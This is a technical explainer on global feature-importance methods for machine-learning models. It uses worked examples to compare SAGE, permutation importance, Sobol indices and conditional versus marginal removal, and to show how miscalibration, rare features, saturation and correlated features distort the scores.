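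SAGEᵢ = (Shapley effect of i) × Var(f).

If Y equals X₁ + X₂·X₃ plus unrelated noise, and the model has learned the formula, the SAGE values are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Permutation importance was 2 for all three features. Both methods use the same model and loss, so X₁ is twice as important as X₂ under SAGE but equally important under permutation only because the two methods count the interaction differently.

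This identity requires conditional removal and a model whose errors are unrelated to the features. It doesn't require independent features, whereas the identity linking permutation importance to the total Sobol index does. If the errors are related to the features, the covariance term raises a feature's SAGE credit when the feature helps predict the errors in the same direction as the model's output, and lowers it when the directions are opposite. If the analyst replaces Y with the model's predictions, R is zero and SAGE divides the output variance regardless of the model's quality.

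With cross-entropy loss, the scores have a meaning in information theory. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the target before any feature is known, and H(Y | X_S) measures the uncertainty that remains on average once S is known. The difference, I(Y; X_S), is the mutual information between the target and the features in S. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Supplementary Materials for Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, prove that for a classifier that outputs the true probability of each class, v_f(S) equals I(Y; X_S). The proof takes two steps:

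1. Averaging the true probabilities over the unknown features, given the known ones, gives the true probabilities given S.
2. The average negative logarithm of those probabilities is H(Y | X_S), or H(Y) when S is empty.

The SAGE value of a feature is then the information it adds about Y, averaged over all the orders in which the features can be added. In the coin-flip example from the first section, the two coins together carry one bit of information about Y. The first coin added contributes nothing and the second contributes the whole bit, so averaging over both orders gives each coin half a bit. For such an ideal classifier, no feature has a negative SAGE value. A trained network is not ideal, so its SAGE values describe the information it uses rather than the information available.

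One number per feature cannot fully describe how much every set of features reduces the loss. Covert and colleagues show that SAGE values are the best additive approximation to v_f under a particular weighting of the sets, which gives the most weight to very small and very large sets and requires an exact match for the empty and full sets. For X₁ + X₂·X₃, the scores of X₁ and X₂ add up to 1.5, but knowing those two features reduces the loss by only 1. X₂ scores 0.5, even though knowing X₂ alone does not reduce the loss.

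### Estimating SAGE by sampling

An exact calculation would need every subset of the features, so the algorithm of Covert and colleagues samples random orders instead:

1. Compute the model's average prediction over the dataset.
2. Draw one record and one random order of the features. Compute the loss of the average prediction on that record.
3. Take the first feature in the order and keep the record's true value for it. Fill in the remaining features with values from m randomly drawn records, run the model on all m versions, and average the predictions.
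4. Compute the loss of this averaged prediction. The fall in loss since the previous step is the feature's contribution in this pass.
5. Add the next feature in the order and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model has the complete record.
6. Return to step 2 for a new record and a new order. After n passes, average each feature's n contributions.

Suppose the target equals X₁ + X₂·X₃ exactly, the record is X₁ = 1, X₂ = 2, X₃ = −1, and m is very large. The true output is −1. If the random order is X₃, X₁, X₂, one pass looks like this:

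| Known features | Averaged prediction | Squared error | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X₃, X₁ | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | −1 | 0 | 4 |

X₁ gets −3 in this pass, although its SAGE value is 1. Knowing X₁ raised the prediction, but the true output was negative because of the product, which was still unknown. X₁ contributes more in other passes, with different records and orders, which brings its average up to 1. The contributions in a pass always add up to the loss of the average prediction minus the loss of the full model on that record, a difference of 1 here.

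A run with n passes, d features and m fill-in records takes about n × d × m model evaluations. With 1,000 passes, 10 features and 128 fill-in records, that is 1.28 million, compared with 51,000 for the permutation example with as many records and features. Computing the Shapley values of the loss for each record separately and then averaging them gives the same scores, because of additivity. Covert and colleagues found that this method needed between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations, since it estimates each record's values precisely before averaging.

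Increasing n and increasing m reduce different errors. More passes reduce the random scatter from the choice of records and orders. The standard error of each score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many passes. A small m adds an error that more passes do not remove, because the average of m predictions still contains noise from the filled-in values. Under squared error, this noise increases the loss of every incomplete set. With 128 independently drawn records, the increase is less than 1% of the variance that the missing features cause.

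Covert and colleagues suggest stopping once the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This rule suits a bar chart, where errors of that size are barely visible. It works less well for separating weak features from useless ones, because a feature whose true score is 1% of the gap could have a standard error just as large.

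The standard errors also yield confidence intervals, but Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) left these out of the statistical inference tools in their R package, *xplainfi*, because it is unclear how often such intervals contain the true value. The intervals reflect the randomness of the sampling, but not how the scores would change if the network were retrained on new data.

Shapley effects can also be estimated from random orders of the features. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) describes an estimator that is right on average for every feature, and whose variance falls in proportion to 1/N under some conditions, where N is the sample size. The estimates add up, on average, to the variance of the output. By default, the software documented in SciML's *Shapley Method* goes through all possible orders (3,628,800 for ten features). It samples random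 orders only if the user asks for a limited number.

### Which removal the software uses

Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal, which requires drawing values for the missing features from their distribution given the known ones. That distribution is rarely known, so in their 2020 experiments they drew the values from the marginal distribution instead. Each set of drawn values comes from one real record, so the values are consistent with each other but may not be consistent with those of the known features.

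This substitution changes the value function whenever it changes the averaged predictions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scores for single predictions, that marginal and conditional value functions agree when the features are mutually independent but otherwise lead to different Shapley values. These values can differ widely, as they do for the lung-capacity model, which outputs weight although the true value equals height. The average prediction has a squared error of 1 and the full model has 0.4, so both versions of SAGE divide the difference of 0.6 among the features.

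| | Weight | Height | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SAGE | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Marginal SAGE | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Under conditional removal, height gets four times as much credit as weight, even though the model uses only weight. If height is added first, the averaged prediction is 0.8 times height, with an error of 0.04, and height contributes 0.96. Adding weight then raises the error to 0.4, so weight contributes −0.36. If weight is added first, it contributes 0.6 and height contributes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.12 for weight and 0.48 for height.

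Marginal removal draws weights from the whole population even when height is known, so the averaged prediction stays at 0 until the model receives the person's real weight. Height therefore adds nothing, whether it is revealed before or after weight.

Covert and colleagues still prefer conditional removal in principle. The conditional average is the closest to the full model of all predictions that use only the features in S, so it does not exaggerate the damage from losing the other features. It also keeps the link with mutual information and avoids impossible records. Marginal removal loses all three advantages when features are correlated, but its scores describe the model's formula more directly, which is usually what an engineer debugging a network wants.

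The choice matters most for features that the model ignores. Under marginal removal, they always get zero. Covert and colleagues mention race as an example: a model that never sees race but relies on postal codes gives race a marginal score of zero, even if postal codes largely reveal it. Under conditional removal, race is certain to get zero if it says nothing about the model's predictions, whichever other features are already known. If postal codes reveal it, it can receive credit. A regulator concerned with discrimination could reasonably regard the marginal zero as an underestimate, although it is correct about the formula. (Exact duplicates always share credit equally under conditional removal, but not necessarily under marginal removal.)

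Under either method, a feature the model uses can still get zero. If Y = X₁ with mean 0 and the model outputs 2X₁, its squared error equals that of always predicting 0, so the SAGE value of X₁ is zero even though X₁ determines the entire output.

The most direct way to compute SAGE is with *SAGE*, the Python package by its inventors, Covert, Lundberg and Lee. Its introductory example uses marginal removal with 128 fill-in records. To get closer to the conditional definition, the user can train a surrogate, a second model that learns to predict the first model's output from incomplete records. The user can also fill each missing feature with a fixed default value, which the documentation describes as fast but low-quality. If the user supplies no labels, the package computes Shapley effects, but with marginal removal these match Song and colleagues' definition only if the features are independent,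 or in special cases.

Burk and colleagues compare the available packages. Both xplainfi and the Python package fippy offer marginal and conditional SAGE. For the conditional version, xplainfi users must choose how to model the dependence between features. A normal distribution is fast but handles only continuous features. Tree-based methods also handle categorical features, but one of them, adversarial random forests, takes more time and memory.

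This choice can alter the scores. When Burk and colleagues ran conditional SAGE on the bike rental data with a normal distribution, xplainfi and fippy gave different scores to some features. They suspect that the packages implement the distribution slightly differently, and that the effect was made worse by categories coded as integers, which a normal distribution fits poorly. On the same data, marginal scores from the inventors' package also differed from those of the other two. A published SAGE value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the package and the removal method. If a paper gives neither, marginal removal is the safer guess.

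The R package vimp fits a new model for each sampled set of features instead of filling in values, and divides the resulting predictive power by the Shapley rule. This measures the information in the data rather than the behaviour of one network, but it requires training many models. In the lung-capacity example, the best predictor from weight alone explains 64% of the variance in lung capacity, and height alone explains all of it. Weight would score 0.32 and height 0.68, the reverse of their Shapley effects for the model that outputs weight.

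## Why can an influential feature score low even when features are independent?

A feature can change a model's output substantially and still score close to zero, even when it is independent of every other feature. Its effect may not improve accuracy, it may occur in very few records, or the output being scored may already be near its limit. First-order Sobol indices also miss interactions, but total indices include them. Marginal and conditional removal agree when features are independent, so the choice between them doesn't explain any of the low scores in this section.

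### A coefficient twice too large

Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where both features are independent and standard normal, and a badly trained model outputs f = X₁ + 2·X₂. A one-unit rise in X₂ changes the output twice as much as a one-unit rise in X₁, yet X₂'s SAGE value is zero.

| Score | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol index (first-order and total) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 4 |
| SAGE value | 1 | 0 |

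The Sobol indices split an output variance of 1 + 4 = 5. For permutation importance, the baseline error Y − f = −X₂ has a mean square of 1. Shuffling X₁ alone raises this to 3, and shuffling X₂ alone raises it to 5.

SAGE starts from the average prediction, 0, which has a mean squared error of 2. Revealing X₁ lowers this by 1, whether or not X₂ is already known. Revealing X₂ after X₁ changes the error from X₂ to −X₂, so the prediction is off by the same amount in the opposite direction and the squared error stays the same. Revealing X₂ first doesn't help either, because the error, Y − 2X₂ = X₁ − X₂, still has a mean square of 2.

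For squared error, the previous section wrote SAGE's value function as Var(f_S) + 2Cov(Y − f, f_S), where f_S is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The covariance of f with f_S equals the variance of f_S, so this simplifies to

v(S) = 2Cov(f_S, Y) − Var(f_S).

The first term grows as the prediction follows the target more closely. The second is a penalty that grows as the prediction varies more, whether or not that variation is useful.

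In a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is the same in every joining order. Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data*, show that the SAGE value of a feature X with coefficient β is then

2β·Cov(Y, X) − β²·Var(X).

The SAGE value is highest when β equals the best slope, Cov(Y, X)/Var(X). It falls to zero at twice the best slope and is negative beyond that or when β has the wrong sign. The same steps work for any additive model if g(X), the feature's whole contribution to the output, replaces βX. The SAGE value is then negative when Cov(g(X), Y) is less than half of Var(g(X)).

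Permutation importance follows a different rule, and its score here is 2β·Cov(Y, X). This is the sum of the two terms in the formula from the section on permutation, which are 2β²Var(X) and 2βCov(Y, X) − 2β²Var(X). In the next table, the model's coefficient on X₂ varies while the true coefficient stays at 1.

| Coefficient on X₂ | Output variance from X₂ | Permutation importance | SAGE value |
|---|---|---|---|
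| −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | −3 |

With a coefficient of 3, X₂ produces nine times as much output variance as X₁ but ranks last by SAGE. Permutation importance keeps rising with the coefficient because shuffling leaves the oversized coefficient in place and multiplies it by a value from another row. SAGE averages the feature out, which removes both the harm and the benefit of the oversized coefficient. Permutation importance and SAGE can therefore disagree about the same feature in the same model, even though both use the loss.

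Covert and colleagues define important features as those whose absence makes the model perform worse. By that definition, the zero in the first table is correct, because this model performs no worse without X₂. But performance is only one of the meanings people give to importance. As a measure of response, the zero is badly wrong, since X₂ produces 80% of the output's variance. Anyone interested in response can use the model's own output as the target, which changes the SAGE values to 1 and 4. The zero is also wrong as a measure of information, because X₂ on its own explains half the variance of Y.

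In real data, too, a feature can contribute less to a model's accuracy even though the model responds to it as before. In the bank-marketing test of Covert and colleagues, shifting the month column lowered its SAGE value, but the model was the same and so responded to each month in the same way.

### Overconfident and overfitted networks

A network can exaggerate all its effects by the same factor. Suppose its predictions move k times as far from their mean as they should, so that k = 1 is the best possible predictor. This scaling multiplies the covariance in v(S) by k and the variance by k², so every SAGE value changes by a factor of k(2 − k). It multiplies permutation importance by k and doesn't change the Sobol indices.

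At k = 1.5, every SAGE value shrinks by a quarter and the ranking stays the same. At k = 2, every SAGE value is zero, even though the network responds to every feature twice as strongly as it should. Uneven exaggeration is a bigger problem when comparing features because it can change their order, as it did for X₁ and X₂.

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) explains this more generally in terms of excess risk, the amount by which a model's risk exceeds that of the ideal model, the best predictor from the same features. Under the paper's assumptions, and apart from sampling error, the difference between a feature's SAGE values in the trained and ideal models depends on how much the excess risk changes when the feature is added to each set of other features. In the example with coefficient 2, X₂ would have a SAGE value of 1 in the ideal model. Adding it to either set of other features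 raises the excess risk by 1, so its SAGE value in the trained model is 0.

Overfitting can also make a model respond to features that are unrelated to the target. If Cov(Y, X) is zero, the formulas above give a permutation importance of exactly 0 and a SAGE value of −β²Var(X). Shuffling the column on new data does not increase the loss on average, however large the coefficient, because the original values were no more related to the target than the shuffled ones.

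In an extreme example from the textbook chapter *Feature Importance*, a support vector machine was trained to predict a random target from 50 random features in 200 records. Its average absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on test data, compared with 0.78 on test data for always predicting 0. If the features are also independent of one another, a shuffled test record has the same distribution as a real one, so every feature has an expected permutation importance of zero under any loss. The SAGE values for absolute error would add up to roughly 0.78 − 0.82 = −0.04 across all 50 features, even though the model's predictions depend entirely on those features.

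The chapter discusses whether the importances should be zero, because no feature improves predictions on new data, or should reflect how much the model depends on each feature. *PFI*, a chapter of a course book on interpretable machine learning, supports the first answer, on the grounds that scores from training data make a feature look important when the model has only overfitted. Scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* also lists the method's use on unseen data as an advantage, since the scores built into decision trees can favour features that don't help predict unseen data.

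These near-zero scores are correct for somebody who wants to know which features predict the target. For somebody debugging the support vector machine, 50 such scores are nearly useless, because a model that doesn't use its inputs would score about the same. Scores computed on training data do show that the model uses the features, but they mix its response to the features with the outcomes it has memorised. Using the model's own predictions as the target is again the cleaner option.

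Johnsen and colleagues compared scores from training and test data in a simulation with 6 real features and 94 noise features. Their model, an ensemble of 230 small decision trees, used 62 of the 100 features, at least 56 of which were noise. They scored selected features with sub-SAGE, a variant of SAGE that needs less computation because it adds the feature only to the empty set, to each other feature alone and to all the others together. On the training data, one noise feature appeared to have some influence. On the test data, the 95% interval for its score ran from −0.030 to 0.005, mostly below zero, as expected from the formula for an irrelevant feature.

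Negative scores also occur with neural networks. Covert and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits. Permutation importance gave the pixels noisy scores, many of them negative in the centre of the image. SAGE's scores were much more plausible, with high values in the centre. If a classifier outputs the true probabilities, no permutation score is negative on average, because any other prediction has a higher expected cross-entropy. Negative scores therefore come from either sampling noise or a network that doesn't output the true probabilities. Both are likely here, since a single pixel out of 784 hardly affects the loss. The pixels are also strongly correlated, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of miscalibration.

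### One patient in a hundred

Overshooting and overfitting are faults in the model, but an influential feature can also score low in a perfect model if the feature rarely takes the value that matters.

Suppose a patient's reaction to a drug equals the dose, standardised to variance 1, plus 3 if the patient has an allergy. One patient in a hundred has the allergy, independently of the dose, and the model has learned this formula exactly. The allergy's variance is 3² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.089, about 8% of the total of 1.089. SAGE gives the allergy 0.089 and the dose 1, and permutation importance gives them 0.178 and 2. On all these scores the dose is about eleven times as important, but in an allergic patient the allergy raises the reaction as much as increasing the dose by three standard deviations would.

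The share depends heavily on how common the allergy is:

| Patients with the allergy | Allergy's share of output variance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| none in the sample | exactly 0 |

The model's formula is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 1%, the allergy would need an effect of about 10, instead of 3, to account for as much variance as the dose.

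Shuffling the allergy feature leaves its value unchanged for about 98% of patients, so their error stays the same. For the other 2% or so, the value flips between "yes" and "no", which raises their squared error by 9. Averaging the increase over all patients gives a score of 0.178.

If nobody in the evaluation data has the allergy, the column is constant and every shuffle leaves it as it was. All the repetitions then give zero, so the error bar has zero length too and the result looks perfectly certain. This is not a far-fetched accident. A random test set of 200 patients has a 13% chance of containing no allergic patient. SAGE has the same blind spot, because it fills in missing values from records that all contain "no". Sobol indices escape it only if the analyst draws the inputs from some wider distribution.

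The simulation by Johnsen and colleagues contains a rare feature of this sort, though in a tree model instead of a network. The feature is a count, like the number of copies of a rare gene variant, and is 0 in 92% of records, 1 in nearly 8% and 2 in 0.16%. It interacts with a more common count, and when that count is 2, a value of 2 for the rare feature raises the outcome by 3.7. The rare feature's sub-SAGE interval on 3,200 test records ran from −0.043 to 0.040. Under the simulation's formula, even a perfect model would give it only about 0.016, compared with about 42 for the strongest feature. The trained model also greatly underestimated the effect of a value of 2, which is unsurprising because only about 13 of its 8,000 training records would have had that value.

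A defender of these scores can say that a global score is an average over a population and that 8% is the correct average. If a hospital stopped recording allergies, its average squared error would rise by only 0.089. A tiny score can also be distinguished from noise. Johnsen and colleagues analyzed obesity data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, using 20,000 people who were not part of the training data. They gave a well-known variant near the FTO gene an interval of 0.0006 to 0.0016, which excludes zero.

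So the low score correctly reflects the feature's effect on accuracy and output variance across the population. It is wrong if importance means the size of the effect on the patients who experience it. To measure that, the analyst can shuffle the column across all patients but average the rise in error over only the allergic ones. The shuffle removes the allergy from about 99% of them, so the score is 9 × 0.99 = 8.9, against 2 for the dose. Shuffling only among allergic patients would give a score of zero, because the column is constant among them.

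Local scores don't always solve this problem, because they depend on a reference value. Koenen and Wright (2024) point out in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that a feature with a large coefficient can get a local score near zero when its value is close to the reference. If the reference for the allergy is "no", 99 in 100 patients get a local score of zero for it, so someone who inspected a few dozen predictions could easily conclude that the model ignores allergies.

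### A classifier with no room to move

A neural network that answers a yes-or-no question usually computes a score z, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid is steep near z = 0 and almost flat, or saturated, far from it. Raising z from −2 to 2 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, but raising z by the same amount from 6 to 10 raises it only from 0.9975 to 0.99995. If the true answer is yes, the first change lowers the cross-entropy by 2 and the second by 0.0024.

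A network that detects a disease from a scan and a blood marker shows how this affects global scores. The scan is positive (+1) or negative (−1), and the marker is high (+1) or low (−1). The two are independent, and both values of each are equally common. The network computes z = 8·scan + 4·marker, and its predicted probabilities are correct.

| Scan | Marker | z | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
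| positive | high | 12 | 0.999994 |
| positive | low | 4 | 0.982 |
| negative | high | −4 | 0.018 |
| negative | low | −12 | 0.000006 |

The marker's coefficient is half the scan's. How important it appears depends on what the analyst scores:

| Quantity scored | Scan | Marker | Marker relative to scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of z | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| Rise in cross-entropy after shuffling | 3.93 | 0.036 | 0.9% |
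| Variance of the probability | 0.241 | 0.00008 | 0.03% |
| Fall in accuracy after shuffling | 0.49 | 0 | 0% |

The accuracy score is exactly zero because the network predicts yes whenever the probability exceeds one half, and changing the marker never moves the probability across that threshold. The marker adds little variance to the probability because the scan has already pushed it close to 0 or 1. Cross-entropy is more sensitive because shuffling the marker can give a probability of 0.000006 to a patient whose real risk is 1.8%, and the loss is very large if that patient turns out to be ill.

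The first and third rows both measure response, in the sense used earlier, yet they differ by a factor of more than 700. A Sobol index for a classifier therefore means little unless the analyst says whether the output was z or the probability. If there are more than two classes, the analyst must also say which class the output refers to.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons with local methods. Koenen and Wright note that most attribution methods for neural networks ignore the final activation, which turns scores into class probabilities, and explain the value before it. They treat this as a reason why studying only regression networks does little to limit their findings. That seems reasonable for comparing such methods with one another, but it may not hold for comparisons with permutation importance or SAGE, which normally use a loss calculated from the probabilities. In the disease example,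 a local method that explains z would give the marker half the scan's score, and permutation importance based on accuracy would give it zero, though both methods would be correct.

Permutation importance works with any metric, according to scikit-learn's documentation, so an analyst who finds accuracy too coarse can use cross-entropy instead. Johnsen and colleagues consider the training loss a reasonable default but allow exceptions. For example, if a model was trained with weighted cross-entropy, the unweighted version may be easier to interpret.

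Whether the marker's score of zero is wrong depends on how doctors use the predicted probability. If they treat everyone whose probability of disease is above 50%, the marker changes nobody's treatment and zero is correct. If they send everyone above 1% for further tests, the marker alone determines which patients with a negative scan are sent. A high marker raises those patients' risk of disease from 0.0006% to 1.8%, so a score of zero understates its influence.

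A model that predicts only the target's average can also leave out a feature that affects the target in other ways. Ewald and colleagues describe a target whose average depends only on X₂, while X₁ determines how widely it scatters around that average. The best predictor under squared error is the average, so it ignores X₁, and permutation importance gives X₁ zero. This score is correct for the model, since X₁ affects neither its predictions nor their accuracy, but it doesn't reflect the information X₁ carries about the target's spread. A network trained to predict a range as well as an average would need X₁.

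## What do correlated features do to the scores?

Correlation between features can lower or raise their permutation importance, and studies have reported both effects. Scores fall when training spreads one effect over several features that carry the same information, and they rise when shuffling creates records unlike the training data and the model predicts badly for them. Both can happen in one model, so an analyst can't infer from correlation alone whether the scores are too low or too high.

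### One effect in two columns

Suppose Y = X₁, where X₁ has mean 0 and variance 1. If the model outputs X₁, the feature has a permutation importance of 2 and a SAGE value of 1. Now add an exact copy of X₁, called X₂, and train a linear model w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ by gradient descent, starting with both weights at zero. Because the two columns are identical, the weights have the same gradient at every step, and both end at ½.

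The new model, f = (X₁ + X₂)/2, makes the same predictions as the old one but has different scores. Shuffling X₂ changes the output by half the difference between two independent values, which has a mean square of 2/4 = 0.5. For SAGE with marginal removal, revealing the first copy moves the prediction halfway to the true value and lowers the error from 1 to 0.25. Revealing the second copy removes the remaining 0.25. Averaging over the two orders gives each copy (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5.

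Conditional permutation draws a feature's replacement values from its distribution given the other features. It gives each copy of a duplicated feature a score of 0, because the other copy determines the value, so the replacement always equals the original. LOCO also gives each copy a score of 0, because the retrained model puts all the weight on the remaining copy.

With k copies, each gets a weight of 1/k:

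| Copies | Permutation importance of each | Marginal SAGE value of each | Conditional permutation | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| k ≥ 2 | 2/k² | 1/k | 0 | 0 |

SAGE values still add up to 1, whereas the permutation scores add up to only 2/k. This drop in the permutation scores can change the ranking. Suppose the target is Y = X₁ + 0.6·Z, where Z is independent of X₁ and also has variance 1. Z has a permutation importance of 0.72, well below X₁'s score of 2. If X₁ appears twice in the data, each copy scores only 0.5 and Z ranks first. Under SAGE, Z scores 0.36 and ranks first only if X₁ appears at least three times.

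A score of 0.5 describes the column correctly, since changing one copy alone by one unit moves the output by half a unit. But it understates the influence of whatever the columns measure. If both columns record the same temperature, a one-unit change in temperature changes both and moves the output by a full unit.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues think this kind of dilution is a defect. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), they propose an axiom that merging redundant features should leave explanations of single predictions consistent. For example, recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor looks important. Shapley scores have trouble meeting this axiom because their total is fixed. If two interchangeable copies share a credit of 1 equally, each gets 0.5, while the merged feature would get 1.

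### Features that overlap without being copies

Gregorutti and colleagues analyzed features that overlap only partially. They assume that the features and the target are jointly normal. Each of the p features has variance 1 and covariance τ with the target, and every pair of features has correlation c.

By symmetry, the best predictor gives all the features the same coefficient α. A feature's covariance with the target then has two parts: α from its own effect, and αc from each of the other p − 1 features. Setting the sum equal to τ gives α = τ/(1 − c + pc). By the linear-model formula from the section on permutation importance, the score is 2α², so

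PI = 2·[τ / (1 − c + pc)]².

The table shows this score for τ = 0.7. The last column is the limit as c approaches 1, which corresponds to exact copies.

| Number of features p | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.436 | 0.271 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.157 | 0.072 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.109 | 0.046 | 0.039 |

If the target has variance 1 and c = 0.5, a model with one feature explains 49% of that variance and a model with five explains 82%. Despite the better fit, each feature's score in the five-feature model is only a ninth of the single feature's score.

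The formula describes an ideal linear predictor, so Gregorutti and colleagues checked it on random forests of 1,000 trees. In one experiment they varied the correlation between two features, and in another they raised the number of features from 2 to 62. In both, the forests' scores, averaged over 100 simulations, followed the formula's curve. With 62 features and c = 0.5, the formula gives each feature a score of about 0.001.

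In another of their examples, two features each have a covariance of 0.7 with the target and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Four independent features each have a covariance of 0.6 with the target. By the formula, the correlated features score 0.27 each and the other four score 0.72 each, so the two most informative features tie for fifth place. If the analyst drops one of them and retrains, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it takes first place. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the scores after each elimination instead of relying on a single ranking computed at the start.

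Negative correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ and the two features have a correlation of −0.5. Each feature's covariance with Y is 0.5. An uncorrelated feature with that covariance would score 0.5, but each of these scores 2, although the variance of Y is only 1. The scores are higher because the features partly cancel each other in real records, and shuffling one removes the cancellation.

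All these comparisons fix each feature's covariance with the target and let the coefficients change. If the coefficients are fixed instead, a feature's score in a correctly learned linear model is 2α² regardless of the correlation. This explains part of the disagreement in the literature, because studies that report falling scores often hold different quantities constant from those that report rising scores.

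### Different models that make the same predictions

How a model divides the weight between copies depends on how it was trained. In the linear model above, gradient descent never changes the difference w₁ − w₂. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the permutation scores are 0.98 and 0.18. In a network with hidden layers, gradient descent also preserves the difference between the two weights that connect the copies to each hidden unit. A network that starts from small random weights should therefore divide the effect almost evenly. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, makes the division more even.

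A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, and the possible splits on two copies of a feature are identical. If the software breaks ties by taking the first column, X₁ gets the whole score and X₂ gets zero. Random forests consider only a random subset of the features at each split, so both copies get some use. The lasso, a sparse linear regression, penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights. This penalty does not favor sharing the effect between the copies, because it is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for two weights of ½.

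With exact copies, any two weights that add up to 1 predict Y perfectly:

| Model | Permutation importance (X₁, X₂) | Marginal SAGE (X₁, X₂) | Conditional SAGE (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3X₁ − 2X₂ | 18, 8 | 3, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

No accuracy test on real records can distinguish these models, because they differ only where X₁ and X₂ are unequal, and the data contain no such record. Shuffling creates such records, so the models get different permutation importance scores. The score of 18 is correct for the third model, which would make large errors if one of the two columns were wrong. But its coefficients of 3 and −2 fit the data no better than ½ and ½ would.

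### Predictions where there are no data

Flexible models have much more freedom than this outside their data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, argue that this freedom is why permutation importance often exaggerates correlated features. They simulated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and this target:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + 0·X₆ + 0.5·X₇ + 0.8·X₈ + 1.2·X₉ + 1.5·X₁₀ + noise.

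Only X₁ and X₂ can be correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0 or 0.9, and the coefficients are the same in both cases. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression on 2,000 records. They ranked the features by shuffling each one in the training data, and averaged the rankings over repeated simulations.

When the features were independent, all three models ranked them by the size of their coefficients. When X₁ and X₂ were correlated, the forest and the network ranked them above X₃, X₄ and X₅, although all five have a coefficient of 1, and often above X₉, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regression still ranked the features by the size of their coefficients.

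A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The target is X₁ plus a little noise, and X₂ is irrelevant but closely correlated with X₁. The real records lie near the diagonal of a square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but shuffling X₂ scatters them over the whole square.

Shuffling X₂ might move a record from (0.9, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), a corner with no training data. Every tree still assigns that corner to one of its leaves, the rectangles within which it predicts a constant. Some of these leaves extend up to the real records near (0.9, 0.9) and predict about 0.9, while others extend sideways to the records near (0.1, 0.1) and predict about 0.1. If the trees are evenly divided between the two, the forest predicts 0.5. The right answer is still about 0.9, so X₂ gets credit for an error of 0.4 that arises only because the forest had no training data in that corner.

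Extrapolation can also lower the score of the feature that matters. If the shuffle changes X₁ from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves X₂ at 0.9, a correct model predicts 0.1, and its squared error against the true value of 0.9 is 0.64. The forest again predicts about 0.5, so its squared error is about 0.16. The score of X₁ is too low because the forest relies partly on X₂ when X₁ is low and X₂ is high.

This doesn't explain why X₁ and X₂ both rose in the ten-feature simulation. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated features with effects in the same direction produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often and fit their effects more closely, especially near the edges of the data.

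In neural networks, the problem is mainly that predictions are inconsistent from one trained network to another. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the smaller simulation, and the predictions varied much more away from the diagonal than near it. Random fluctuations add their variance to the squared error, so they inflate the score whether they raise or lower the predictions.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation in different software and got a different result for the network. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest's scores for X₁ and X₂ rose, but those of the network and the linear regression stayed close to their values for independent features. Their network explained about 99% of the target's variance on new data, compared with 85% for the forest. The difference is probably because a network that has learned an almost exactly linear function extends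 it correctly into the empty corners. A network can therefore still produce Hooker and Mentch's result, depending on how well it fits.

The two papers also disagree about the right score. For the true formula, shuffling gives X₁ a score of 0.167 at either correlation. Hooker and Mentch treat this as the reference because it matches the coefficient. Borgonovo and colleagues use the conditional score as ground truth, and that score falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9. By their standard, the network's score of about 0.167 is then five times too high, even though the network has learned the formula and extrapolates well.

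They trained a network with two layers of seven units on the Boston housing data, which record house values and 13 features of 506 districts. Its most important features were access to highways and the property tax rate, which are strongly correlated. Ordinary shuffling gave highway access a score about four times as high as their restricted shuffling did, yet they describe the effect of extrapolation on the network as low. They may be right despite the fourfold gap, because restricting the shuffle also removes credit for information the two features share. In the ten-feature simulation, losing that credit was enough to cause a fivefold drop.

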